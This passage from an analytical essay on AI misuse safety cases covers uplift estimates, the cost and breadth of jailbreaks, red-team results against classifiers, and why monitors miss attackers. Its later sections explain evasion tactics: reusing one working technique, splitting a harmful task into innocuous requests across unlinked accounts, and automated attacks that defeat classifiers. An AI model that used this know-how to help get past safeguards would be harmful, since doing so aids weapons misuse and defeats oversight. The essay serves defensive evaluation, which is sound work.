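| Each request costs 1.8 days of jailbreaking | 1 − exp(−t/10000) | 0.06 | 0 |
| A universal jailbreak costs 30 days, once | 0 until day 30, then 1 − exp(−(t − 30)/1000) | 0.34 | 0.28 |

Without safeguards, a user who makes 5 requests a day spends 0.2 days on each. If jailbreaking adds another 0.2 days, each request takes twice as long and the expected number of successes falls by about half. If it adds 1.8 days, each request takes ten times as long, which cancels the model's advantage. The developer then multiplies the expected number of successes by D, the harm per success, to get the expected harm. If each success killed 100 people, safeguards that add 0.2 days per request would leave an uplift of about 23 expected deaths a year.

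Thirty days of searching for a universal jailbreak protects slightly less than 0.2 days of effort per request, though it sounds like a much bigger obstacle. The search stops the 39% of attempts that would have ended within 30 days, but everyone who gets past day 30 can use the model as if it had no safeguards. The search would have to take about 135 days to reduce successes to 0.06, which 1.8 days per request achieves. Requiring effort for every request therefore protects far better than requiring it once.

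Account bans can make each request take effort even after someone has a universal jailbreak. Suppose that person loses an account every ten requests and needs five days to replace it. That adds half a day per request, and the expected number of successes falls from 0.34 to 0.10. Bans have this effect only if the developer keeps detecting the misuse after the jailbreak.

The example also shows why the developer should not reduce the pooled curves to an average. Suppose half of all attackers need no time to evade the safeguards and the other half need 3.6 days per request. The average is still 1.8 days, but the expected number of successes is about 0.30, five times what it would be if every attacker needed 1.8 days. Nearly all of that risk comes from the attackers who get through easily, so the developer can learn more about the danger from a red team's best results than from its typical ones.

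### Which assumptions are false

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They say that some are false, without identifying which, but that all can be made conservative. Most look false to some degree, and several make the risk look smaller than it is.

They assume that nobody succeeds in less than two weeks. That may be reasonable for building a biological weapon, but it is doubtful for some cyberattacks. If the assumption is wrong, the estimate leaves out some harm. In the invented example it would leave out little, since attempts shorter than two weeks account for under 3% of successes even without safeguards. If a quick route to harm existed, the estimate could leave out much more, and the developer would have to count short attempts too.

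The calculation also assumes that the number of attempts is fixed and spread evenly over the year. This is almost certainly false, because a capable model may tempt people who would otherwise never have tried. Raising a in both R(post) and R(none) does not solve the problem. Suppose the model doubles the attempts from 10 to 20. Safeguards that take 1.8 days per request to get past still keep each attempt's chance of success at its old level, but the expected number of successes doubles from 0.06 to 0.12. The true uplift is 0.06, while a formula with the same a in both terms gives zero. To be cautious, the developer needs a separate a for each term.

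Attempts are not independent either, since people share jailbreaks. This dependence does not by itself bias the expected number of successes, because expected values add whether or not events are linked, but it does make the worst years worse. Sharing also changes E(r). If someone publishes the 30-day universal jailbreak and the developer does not fix it, nobody else has to spend the 30 days, and the expected successes rise from 0.34 towards 0.57. Testers who search the internet for jailbreaks will detect this after release, but an estimate made before release cannot include it.

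A fourth assumption is that the model affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. A capable model might also help an attacker choose a more damaging plan or avoid arrest. This assumption, too, leads the developer to underestimate risk unless they raise D or p_pre to allow for these effects.

Clymer and colleagues also assume that novices make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, however long each one takes. Real people would skip a heavily guarded request and look the answer up elsewhere, so the estimate of their success is too low. In the invented example, if each request takes 3 days, the calculation gives 0.04 successes, fewer than if the model did not exist. This happens because the attackers in the calculation keep using the model even when it slows them down. A developer can avoid this result by never letting p_post fall below p_none, but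 that still ignores people who use the model only for the requests where it helps most.

The last assumption is that novices make a fixed number of requests per day, Q, and gain nothing from making more. Clymer and colleagues advise setting Q at an upper bound to keep the safety case conservative. That is right when the developer decides how many answers a tester may extract before it retrains the safeguards, because a higher limit makes the test easier for the tester. In the formula for p_post, however, a cautious developer would use a low Q. If novices make more requests to achieve the same progress, they must evade the safeguards more often, which makes the safeguards look better. If evading the safeguards takes 0.2 days per request, raising Q from 5 to 10 cuts the expected successes from 0.29 to 0.20, while lowering it to 2 raises them to 0.41.

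The same arithmetic explains why Clymer and colleagues find their argument hard to make for harms that need only a few requests. An attacker who needs three answers only has to put in the effort for three requests.

They describe the model as "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and urge caution wherever a safety case depends heavily on its details. They still think an uncertain model is usually better than none. Making every input pessimistic would not fully solve the problem, because overly cautious estimates would raise false alarms and burden developers for no benefit.

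### Where the inputs could come from

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial, has come closest to measuring p_none and p_pre. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models with the safety classifiers switched off. In the group with AI models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

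The models did seem to help with parts of the work. On one task, growing cells, 68.8% of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The invented example assumes a factor of about ten. If the factor were 1.4, releasing the model without safeguards would add about 0.02 successes a year, compared with 0.51 in the table.

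A developer could not safely use that factor for a model released now. The trial ended in August 2025, and AI models have improved a lot since. The gap between AI's effect on physical work and its effect on computer-based work is also large. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI can let people with limited training match or outperform experts on biology tasks done at a computer. A single curve p(t) for the whole pathway hides this difference. If AI removes most of the computer work but little of the laboratory work, safeguards on computer-based requests may affect the total time less than the formula suggests.

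Where there are no measurements, developers have to ask experts, whose record is mixed. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the trial's results. The median prediction for the group without AI was 12%, which was not far off. The median for the group with AI was 27%, about five times the true figure. Virologists did worst, predicting 40%, and people with a strong forecasting record did best, at 16%.

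These errors would have made a safety case too cautious, but experts have also erred in the other direction. Most participants in the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Threat-model experts who underestimated AI capabilities by as much would set p_pre too low.

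The same survey can be used to estimate risk with and without safeguards directly, instead of through the uplift model. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. This estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and fell to 0.4% if companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen orders. Together, these measures removed most of the added risk in the experts' estimates, but the experts didn't judge them separately, so a developer could not attribute the whole reduction to its own safeguards.

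*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) breaks the estimate into six parts, including how many people have the skills, how many would try, and how many would die if an attack caused an epidemic. In its scenario, a future AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make influenza virus and also helps plan attacks. Righetti estimates that, with no further protections, the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Unlike Clymer and colleagues, Righetti lets the number of attempts change, and doubles the share of graduates who would try.

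These figures are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the second probability is 0.15% to 13%, and the range for expected deaths is 1,200 to 305,000 a year. Eleven reviewers, including six subject experts, gave similar central estimates and were also very uncertain. In the invented example, by comparison, the gap between having no model and having one without safeguards is less than tenfold. A developer with inputs this uncertain could carefully calculate the effect of its safeguards and still not know whether the total was below T.

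### Other models and their limits

An alternative is to estimate each step of an attack separately. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of completing every step, and the damage from a successful attack. They ask experts for a most likely value and a range for each quantity, then run many simulations using values from those ranges. The resulting distribution of yearly damage suits a safety case better than a single number, because a reviewer can see how likely the damage is to exceed a given threshold. The breakdown can also show which steps hold attackers back most, and so where safeguards would help most.

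The drawback of this method is that it requires estimating many more quantities. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies it to cyberattacks. Nine cybersecurity experts took part in estimating how much AI would help attackers. Language models supplied further estimates, which a single expert checked for implausible values.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a critical review that Murray co-wrote and that draws on a workshop with 22 experts, criticizes most models for treating their inputs as unrelated with little justification. Clymer and colleagues do this too. Their formula gives every attacker the same chance of success for a given amount of time, and draws evasion costs separately from time budgets. But people willing to spend a year on an attack may also be better at finding jailbreaks. If so, the estimate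 is too low, because the attackers with the lowest evasion costs are also the ones best placed to take advantage of them. Modelling such links would require more inputs, and with ten inputs there are already 45 pairs to consider.

Jackson and colleagues also object that most risk models describe a single point in time, although attackers and defenders adapt to each other. A model that covers only some routes to harm gives a lower bound on total risk, but showing that risk is below a safety threshold requires an upper bound. Insurers can check a flood model against flood records, but nobody can check these models against outcomes, because the catastrophes they describe have not happened. A developer can only vary a model's inputs and see how much the estimate changes, and Jackson and colleagues warn that it may change a lot.

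They suggest running several different models and looking for agreement. Two models might give different estimates of the yearly damage but still rank the same safeguards in the same order. The uplift model is also better suited to comparing safeguards than to estimating total harm. If the number of attempts stays the same, a and D multiply every term, so errors in them cancel when a developer compares two sets of safeguards. In the invented example, an effort of 0.2 days per request removes just over half of the uplift, whatever a and D are. Whether the rest is below T depends directly on both a and D, and red-teaming can't improve the estimate of either.

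## Claims about how much a jailbreak unlocks

A universal jailbreak, which unlocks everything a model would otherwise refuse, is far more useful to attackers than one that helps with a single request. A developer that concedes its model can be jailbroken therefore has to claim that the remaining jailbreaks are narrow, or that universal ones are too hard to find. According to F5's *adversarial tales*, Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a narrow jailbreak, of a kind that affects every deployed model, was no reason to recall Fable 5.

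Such a claim combines four properties of a jailbreak, which a safety case should address separately:

- Breadth is how many of the tasks on the way to harm the technique works on.
- Reliability is how often it works when an attacker tries it.
- Quality is how good the answers are, compared with those of the same model without safeguards.
- Ease of obtaining is what it costs to find, buy or copy the technique.

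An attacker needs a jailbreak to have some of each property. If any one is close to zero, the jailbreak is nearly harmless, so a developer can base its claim on whichever property it can best show to be that low. But evidence about one property is little help in judging the others. A technique might work on every request but return useless answers, and one that took a year to find takes no effort to copy once someone has posted it.

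### Anthropic's severity scale

In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four scores:

| Axis | What it measures | What raises the score |
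|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Output at the level of an expert, or a large speed-up for experts |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks and types of attack the technique works on | More of them; a technique that works on a single software flaw scores 0 |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack | The model doing more of the work |
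| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Publication; a technique that takes months of specialist work scores 0 |

Capability gain is about expertise in cybersecurity and ease of weaponisation is about skill at using language models, so a jailbreak could help even the best hackers but be so fiddly that few people can make it work.

The assessor adds the four scores. Since the levels are roughly exponential, adding scores resembles multiplying the underlying quantities, much as the uplift model multiplies attempts, chance of success and damage. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops scoring and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. This also matches multiplication, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new adds no harm, however broad and well known it is.

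The assessor may then raise the level but not lower it. The level can go up if a single output is dangerous enough by itself, such as a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software. Anthropic would allow this even if the technique is narrow or unreliable, so a safety case can't show that a jailbreak is safe just by showing that it is narrow. The assessor may also raise the level if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak is much worse when combined with others that haven't been fixed.

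Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw disclosed in December 2021 in a common piece of logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have given attackers something new, so it would rate as more severe than one that leads a model to the flaw today. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain from today's jailbreak is zero and it rates CJS-0.

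This means a known jailbreak can become less severe without anyone fixing it, which is consistent with defining uplift against a world in which the developer does not release the model. Awkwardly, if rival companies release capable models with poor safeguards, jailbreaks of a well-guarded model will score as less severe even though the public is in more danger.

The draft has some gaps for use in a safety case. It has no separate axis for reliability, although a technique whose output is mostly useless scores lower on capability gain. The discoverability score is zero both for a technique that takes months to find and for one that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, but someone else may soon discover the confidential technique if it is easy to find. The largest gap is that an assessor can only score jailbreaks that someone has reported. The scale can help a developer decide how urgently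 to respond to a report, but a safety case also has to cover unreported jailbreaks.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) has long rated flaws in ordinary software on this kind of scale. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* welcomes the idea of one for jailbreaks, arguing that organisations will never fully solve the problem and need a standard way to decide what to fix first. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum also proposed a CVSS-style system. According to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, the Forum's criteria look much like three of Anthropic's axes.

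A shared scale would not settle who does the scoring. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that developers listen to outside testers but dispute how severe their findings are. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies, so he has first-hand experience of such disputes and a stake in them. The rule against lowering a level stops a developer from reducing a total it dislikes, but the developer could still choose low scores on the four axes to begin with.

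### Breadth and cost on the FAR.AI leaderboard

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest public comparison of how much jailbreaks unlock on different companies' models. It uses 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber. A jailbreak succeeds on a request only if automated graders judge the answer compliant, relevant and reasonably complete. It counts as universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in one domain.

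The team built 1,500 candidate jailbreaks by combining 67 known techniques. It drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. Running every candidate on every request would have been impractical, so the team first tried each on eight requests per domain. If a candidate worked on at least half of these, the team tried it on 24 new requests. If it again worked on at least half, the team ran it on the full set of 72.

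| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen candidates | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |

Two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also resisted every candidate jailbreak. For the models that failed, a "universal" jailbreak was usually universal in only one domain. This was true of most of the random finds, while the expert's choices more often covered three or more. Neither Grok 4.5 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro yielded a universal jailbreak in biology. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, is therefore misleading where it says that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that extracted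 harmful information in every domain. The $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain.

Prices like these depend heavily on how the tester counts. The launch post gives $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, the money spent in that domain divided by the number of jailbreaks found. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, has to be sure that it works, and gains little from ten versions of the same idea. Timm and colleagues also modelled an attacker who tries candidates one at a time, giving each a quick check and then testing the promising ones on about 100 requests. That attacker would pay $206, or $954 without the quick check. The models rank in the same order under each method, so the leaderboard is better evidence of which models are harder to jailbreak than of what a jailbreak costs. All the prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

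The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower bound on what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak by this kind of search, not a measured cost. It is only about half the budget that Clymer and colleagues allow a novice, so it cannot by itself show that a novice couldn't afford to find a universal jailbreak of Fable 5.

The test also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, but running them on this scale would have been too expensive. Nobody checked whether the models' answers were accurate. The automated graders also missed about 24% of the answers that human reviewers counted as successful jailbreaks, so the true number of successes is probably higher.

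### Reliability over repeated attempts

A low success rate protects a model only if failed attempts have consequences for the attacker. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers newer models than FAR.AI's first edition, measures how often a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For requests about chemical weapons, the rate was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts on Astra and 12 on Neon. One success may be a single answer, so these rates do not measure how broad the jailbreaks are.

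Attackers can also keep trying within one conversation. Cisco's *proprietary problems* reports tests of 15 models, in which attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 2.19% of the time with a single message and 11.16% over several. For GPT-5.4, the rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68%. Cisco sells security products and has some interest in alarming results, but it also found that attacks on three of the models, all from Amazon, succeeded less often over several messages than with one.

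Unreliable jailbreaks are much less useful if the developer notices the failures, so a developer that relies on jailbreaks being unreliable also relies on its monitoring. Suppose a technique works one time in ten and the developer bans an account after three blocked requests. About 73% of accounts would be banned before getting a single answer. Without bans, the technique would take an average of ten attempts per answer, which a computer can make in minutes.

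### Human testers against Anthropic's classifiers

Human testers can search for better techniques than those on a fixed list. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published by Anthropic researchers in January 2026, compares four versions of the company's classifiers. The eight target requests were about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers recorded a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever a single technique got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of them.

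| Version | Queries by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Techniques that got all eight answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| Classifier that reads requests and answers together | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version, with a probe as the first stage | 198,000 | 1, after 30 hours | 0 |

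Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it flagged 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.38% for Anthropic's original system. Developers can therefore sometimes strengthen safeguards and reduce refusals at the same time.

The researchers conclude that nobody found a universal jailbreak of the production version, but this depends on the definition of "universal". They count a jailbreak as universal only if it gets all eight requests answered, while a footnote defines universal jailbreaks as ones that work on a majority of the requests in a domain. The one high-risk vulnerability got at least six of the eight answered, which is a majority and would also meet FAR.AI's 75% threshold. Someone planning an attack might well find the missing answers elsewhere.

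Testers also found too few vulnerabilities to show that the production version is the strongest. If it were only as good as the two classifiers in sequence, they would have had about a 48% chance of finding no more than one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries. Even at the previous generation's rate, the chance would have been about 12%. The later versions are probably better than the previous generation, since all three had lower rates, but the production version's lead over the other two could easily be luck.

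### What finding nothing proves

Testers who find no universal jailbreak have shown that finding one takes some effort, and statistics can put a number on how much. Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at an average rate of λ per hour, and that every hour of testing is independent and equally likely to succeed. Then

```
chance of no finds in n hours = exp(−λn)

exp(−λn) = 0.05   when   λ ≈ 3/n
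```

If testers find nothing in n hours, the 95% upper bound on the rate of finds is about 3/n per hour, because at any higher rate they would have found something more than 95% of the time. After 1,000 hours without a find, for example, the bound is about 3 finds per 1,000 hours. FAR.AI used this calculation, known as the rule of three, to get the $14,200 bound.

The public will spend far longer than 1,000 hours on a popular model. At the upper bound, 100,000 hours of public effort would produce 300 finds. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero. But if it were 0.7 per 1,000 hours, at which the testers had an even chance of finding nothing, the public would still make about 70 finds. To show with 95% confidence that 100,000 hours would produce fewer than one find on average, testers would need 300,000 hours without a find, or about 150 people working full-time for a year.

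The first discovery of a universal jailbreak matters most, because people share these jailbreaks. If the rate were only 1 per 50,000 hours, a 1,000-hour test would find none 98% of the time, but 100,000 hours of public effort would find at least one 86% of the time. Fable 5's 1,000-hour bounty programme found no universal jailbreaks, which is equally consistent with a model that nobody will ever break this way and one that the public would break many times.

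Even these figures count every hour equally, although a tester's hundredth hour is worth more than the first because testers build on what they have already tried. One of the universal jailbreaks in *Constitutional Classifiers++* took 100 hours to find. If every universal jailbreak of a model took that long, 1,000 hours split among 100 testers would find nothing, because each would stop after ten hours. Despite its size, that total would be almost no evidence of how the model would hold up against someone willing to spend a month. A developer should therefore report both the total hours and how long its most persistent testers worked.

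Skill varies even more than persistence. On the FAR.AI leaderboard, 77% of the expert's candidates were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 6% of the random ones. Testers in Anthropic's bounty programme submitted 569,000 queries to the version with two classifiers in sequence and never found one technique that got all eight requests answered. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks of that version, using automated tools and substantial effort, and a calculation based on the bounty hours alone would have missed them.

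Automation makes hours even harder to compare. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran an automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking against the classifiers Anthropic had deployed on three models. Between 92% and 100% of 25 harmful biology requests got past the classifier. Boundary Point Jailbreaking is one of the adaptive attacks that FAR.AI left out, so a model can resist every attack on the leaderboard and still be vulnerable to it. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, did not test Fable 5.

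Testers are not independent. People in the same programme read the same forums and tend to try similar ideas, so ten of them may cover little more than three would. Attackers can build on what others have published, an advantage testers may not have. The rate in the formula therefore rises over time, and a bound from before release stops applying.

Some differences between testing and deployment favour the developer. Most people who jailbreak models want to get past a single refusal, not find a technique that works on a whole class of weapons questions. Testers are often more skilled than the typical user, are paid for success and don't risk being banned. Developers also repair their safeguards, which may lower the rate of universal jailbreaks. It would therefore be wrong to predict 300 universal jailbreaks from a 1,000-hour test that found none. But a safety case has to support the claim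 that the number will be low, and such a test is weak evidence for it.

A clean test is more informative if the same testers also attack a system known to be weaker. If they break the weaker system, their failure on the new one at least isn't due to a lack of ability or effort. *Constitutional Classifiers++* makes roughly this comparison, since a similar programme found four techniques that got all eight answers from the previous generation. FAR.AI's candidates likewise broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These comparisons make it credible that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are harder to jailbreak than those models, but they don't establish that either is hard enough to jailbreak.

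### Whether jailbroken models perform worse

Even if someone finds a universal jailbreak, a developer might argue that the jailbroken model's answers will be poor. Complicated jailbreaks make a model do work besides answering the question, and researchers call the resulting loss of ability the jailbreak tax. This loss used to be large. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions under normal conditions, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another.

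Zhu and colleagues tested whether this still holds for stronger models. They collected 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards, and applied them to harmless multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks. Because an attacker would look for the best way to phrase a question, they tried ten phrasings with each jailbreak and kept the highest score. Of the five Claude models they tested, the weakest, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score. The strongest, Opus 4.6, lost 7.7% when reasoning at maximum effort.

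| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5: normal score | Haiku 4.5: jailbroken | Opus 4.6: normal score | Opus 4.6: jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| WMDP Bio (knowledge relevant to biological weapons) | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
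| CloningScenarios (multi-step DNA cloning) | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

Much of the improvement comes from stronger models being better at deciphering disguised questions. The average for Opus 4.6 is also slightly misleading, because the model lost about a quarter of its score on the cloning benchmark but only about 3.5% on average across the other four. Jailbreaks seem to reduce performance more on tasks that need many steps of reasoning, although five benchmarks are too few to be sure.

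For a safety case, a jailbroken model's score matters more than the percentage by which the jailbreak lowered it. On every benchmark, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored higher than an unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5, a model from the previous year. Even if a developer expects jailbreaks to reduce a much stronger model's ability by a quarter, releasing that model may still give attackers more help than they have ever had.

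The average across 28 jailbreaks is also the wrong figure to use, because an attacker can choose among them. Most of the 28 do not get past Anthropic's current classifiers. Boundary Point Jailbreaking does, and it lowered Opus 4.6's score by about 2%. Zhu and colleagues found no trade-off between how reliably an attack evades the classifiers and how good the resulting answers are among 135 variants of this attack. They conclude that a loss of capability "is not a reliable component of safety cases for frontier models".

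Their preliminary experiment gives some reason not to dismiss the effect entirely. They had a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training work as an agent on 30 open-ended biology tasks, in which it searched the web and gave instructions to other copies of itself. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Nine jailbreaks reduced that score by an average of 40%, with individual reductions from 1.7% to 75.6%. Even Boundary Point Jailbreaking reduced performance much more here than on the multiple-choice questions. Real misuse, particularly in cybersecurity, is probably more like these tasks than like an exam.

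It is hard to say whether a determined attacker would lose as much performance. The researchers adapted jailbreaks designed for single questions, and they suspect that Boundary Point Jailbreaking did badly because it distracted the agent from its instructions, which an attacker could probably fix. On the other hand, when the jailbreaks used disguised text, between about a quarter and three quarters of the agent's messages reverted to plain text, depending on the technique, and a monitor could have caught those messages. A jailbreak that kept every message disguised might have reduced the agent's performance more.

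A developer that wants to count a jailbroken model's poor answers as protection therefore has to measure them for its own model, on realistic tasks, with the best jailbreaks available. It should also count that protection only once. In the test that Clymer and colleagues describe, poor answers already score lower and so raise the measured effort of evasion, which means the developer should not also lower its estimate of how much a jailbroken model helps an attacker.

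## Claims about monitoring

Even if some jailbreaks work and return useful answers, a developer can argue that it will notice the misuse before anyone does serious harm. Anthropic relied partly on this claim in its case for Fable 5. But monitoring matters most for attacks that have already got past the other safeguards, and these are probably the hardest to detect.

### What developers can detect, and when

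A real-time classifier can stop an answer before the user has read it, but it has to decide within moments and usually has access to only the current conversation. One system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* runs a classifier that needs little compute on every exchange and passes about 10% of exchanges to a more accurate classifier that needs more. Many false alarms from the first classifier are acceptable because they lead to a second check rather than a refusal.

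Log review takes hours or days, so it can use slower models, human judgement and evidence from other conversations. The Frontier Model Forum says that logs also help developers understand what their classifiers miss. But log review prevents harm only if the user still needs more answers or more time to cause it.

Developers look for four different things:

| Target | Evidence needed | What can hide it |
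|---|---|---|
| A harmful request | One conversation | Innocent-looking wording |
| An abusive account | The account's history | Work spread over several accounts, or a stolen account |
| A campaign | Records that link accounts | Accounts with nothing visible in common, or work done on other companies' models |
| A new jailbreak technique | Examples from several users, or a public post | Attackers who keep the technique to themselves |

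Success with one target does not guarantee success with the others. A developer can ban an account without learning which technique its owner used, or block a technique without knowing who has already used it. If the developer keeps logs, it can at least search them for earlier uses.

The claim that the developer will notice in time depends on four narrower claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

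- Monitoring covers all traffic, including requests that arrive through cloud resellers and from customers whose data the developer does not keep.
- It catches a large enough share of real attempts, early enough to matter.
- Reviewers can handle the alerts.
- Bans hold when users return under new identities.

Small weaknesses in monitoring compound. If monitoring covers 90% of attempts, flags 90% of those, and reviewers act in time on 90% of the flags, the developer stops about 73% of attempts. People who return under new names would reduce that share further.

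### False alarms

A model might receive 10 million requests a day, 10 of them malicious. If its monitor flags 90% of malicious requests and 0.1% of harmless ones, it would produce an average of 9 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones a day. Only about one alert in 1,100 would be real, even though the monitor is quite accurate, because harmless requests outnumber malicious ones by a million to one.

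If each alert takes five minutes to review, the developer needs about 104 reviewers working eight hours a day. Each reviewer would see a real attack about once every 12 working days and might well dismiss it out of habit.

A second automated check that kept 90% of the true alerts and only 1% of the false ones would leave reviewers with about 8 true alerts among 100 false ones, which two people could handle. But it would also lower the share of malicious requests that reach a reviewer from 90% to 81%.

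Anthropic's production classifiers flagged 0.05% of requests in the trial on real traffic. At 10 million requests a day, that would be 5,000 flags for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons alone. Blocking that many answers would inconvenience a small fraction of users, but having people read that many conversations every day would be a large operation. A safety case that relies on human review should therefore state how many alerts arrive, how many people read them and how long the queue is.

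Grouping alerts by account makes the true ones easier to find. If all 9 true alerts came from one account and the false ones were scattered across thousands of accounts, that one account would stand out. Attackers can avoid this by using more accounts.

### Misses that repeat

A monitor that misses most malicious requests may still catch most attackers, provided that each attacker has to make many requests. For example, if the monitor has a 5% chance of flagging each request and a harmful project takes 60 requests, the chance of at least one flag is

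```
1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95
```

This assumes that the misses are independent. They probably aren't, because an attacker who finds a technique that works will keep using it. Suppose the monitor always recognises 5% of jailbreak techniques and never recognises the rest. It still flags 5% of malicious requests on average, but an attacker who uses one technique throughout has only a 5% chance of being caught, however many requests the project takes. In an intermediate case, where the monitor never flags half of all techniques and flags the other half 10% of the time, it catches about half of the attackers.

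A developer that tested each technique on a single request would measure the same 5% in all three cases. It can distinguish the cases only by running whole projects with one technique and counting how many the monitor catches.

Detection can also come too late. Even if misses are independent, an attacker has about a 50% chance of making 13 requests without being flagged. Someone who needs only three answers has about an 86% chance of getting them all unnoticed.

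Log monitors and real-time classifiers are likely to miss some of the same malicious requests, especially if the developer trained both on similar examples. Suppose the classifier blocks 80 of 100 malicious requests, and the log monitor flags the same 80 plus 10 more. The developer could truthfully report that its log monitor detects 90% of malicious requests, but the monitor detects only half of the 20 that got past the classifier. A safety case should report this second figure, because the classifier had already stopped the other 80.

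### Harm split into innocent-looking pieces

Misuse is particularly hard to detect when no single request looks harmful. The Frontier Model Forum warns that users can get past classifiers by dividing a task into harmless-looking steps or spreading it across accounts. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or which security tools can detect it in another. Each question could easily come from the company's own security staff.

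Monitoring can miss an attacker if the developer can't link the attacker's requests to one another. Suppose one user in a million is an attacker, and attackers make a certain kind of request three times as often as other users do. One such request raises the odds that its sender is an attacker to only three in a million. If each request counts as independent evidence, 13 of them from one account multiply the odds by 3^13, or about 1.6 million, so the user is more likely than not an attacker. If the same 13 requests come from 13 accounts that the developer can't link, the odds for each account stay at three in a million, which gives the developer no reason to investigate any of them.

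Real evidence is weaker than this, because a professional security tester would also make all 13 requests. If there are 100 such testers for every attacker, the odds that a user is an attacker can't rise above one to 100, however many of these requests the user makes. The developer then has to know who the user is, so monitoring depends partly on identity checks.

A case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives some idea of how much splitting a harmful task across sessions helps an attacker. An Iranian user built surveillance malware through free accounts in 16 single-user organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious direct requests, but Anthropic says its safeguards performed less consistently when the user broke the work into smaller sessions. It gives no rate for the split requests, and the nine-in-ten figure measures refusals, not whether monitoring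 detected the user. A group in Yemen developing guided weapons also divided its work so that no single session revealed the purpose, and the safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests.
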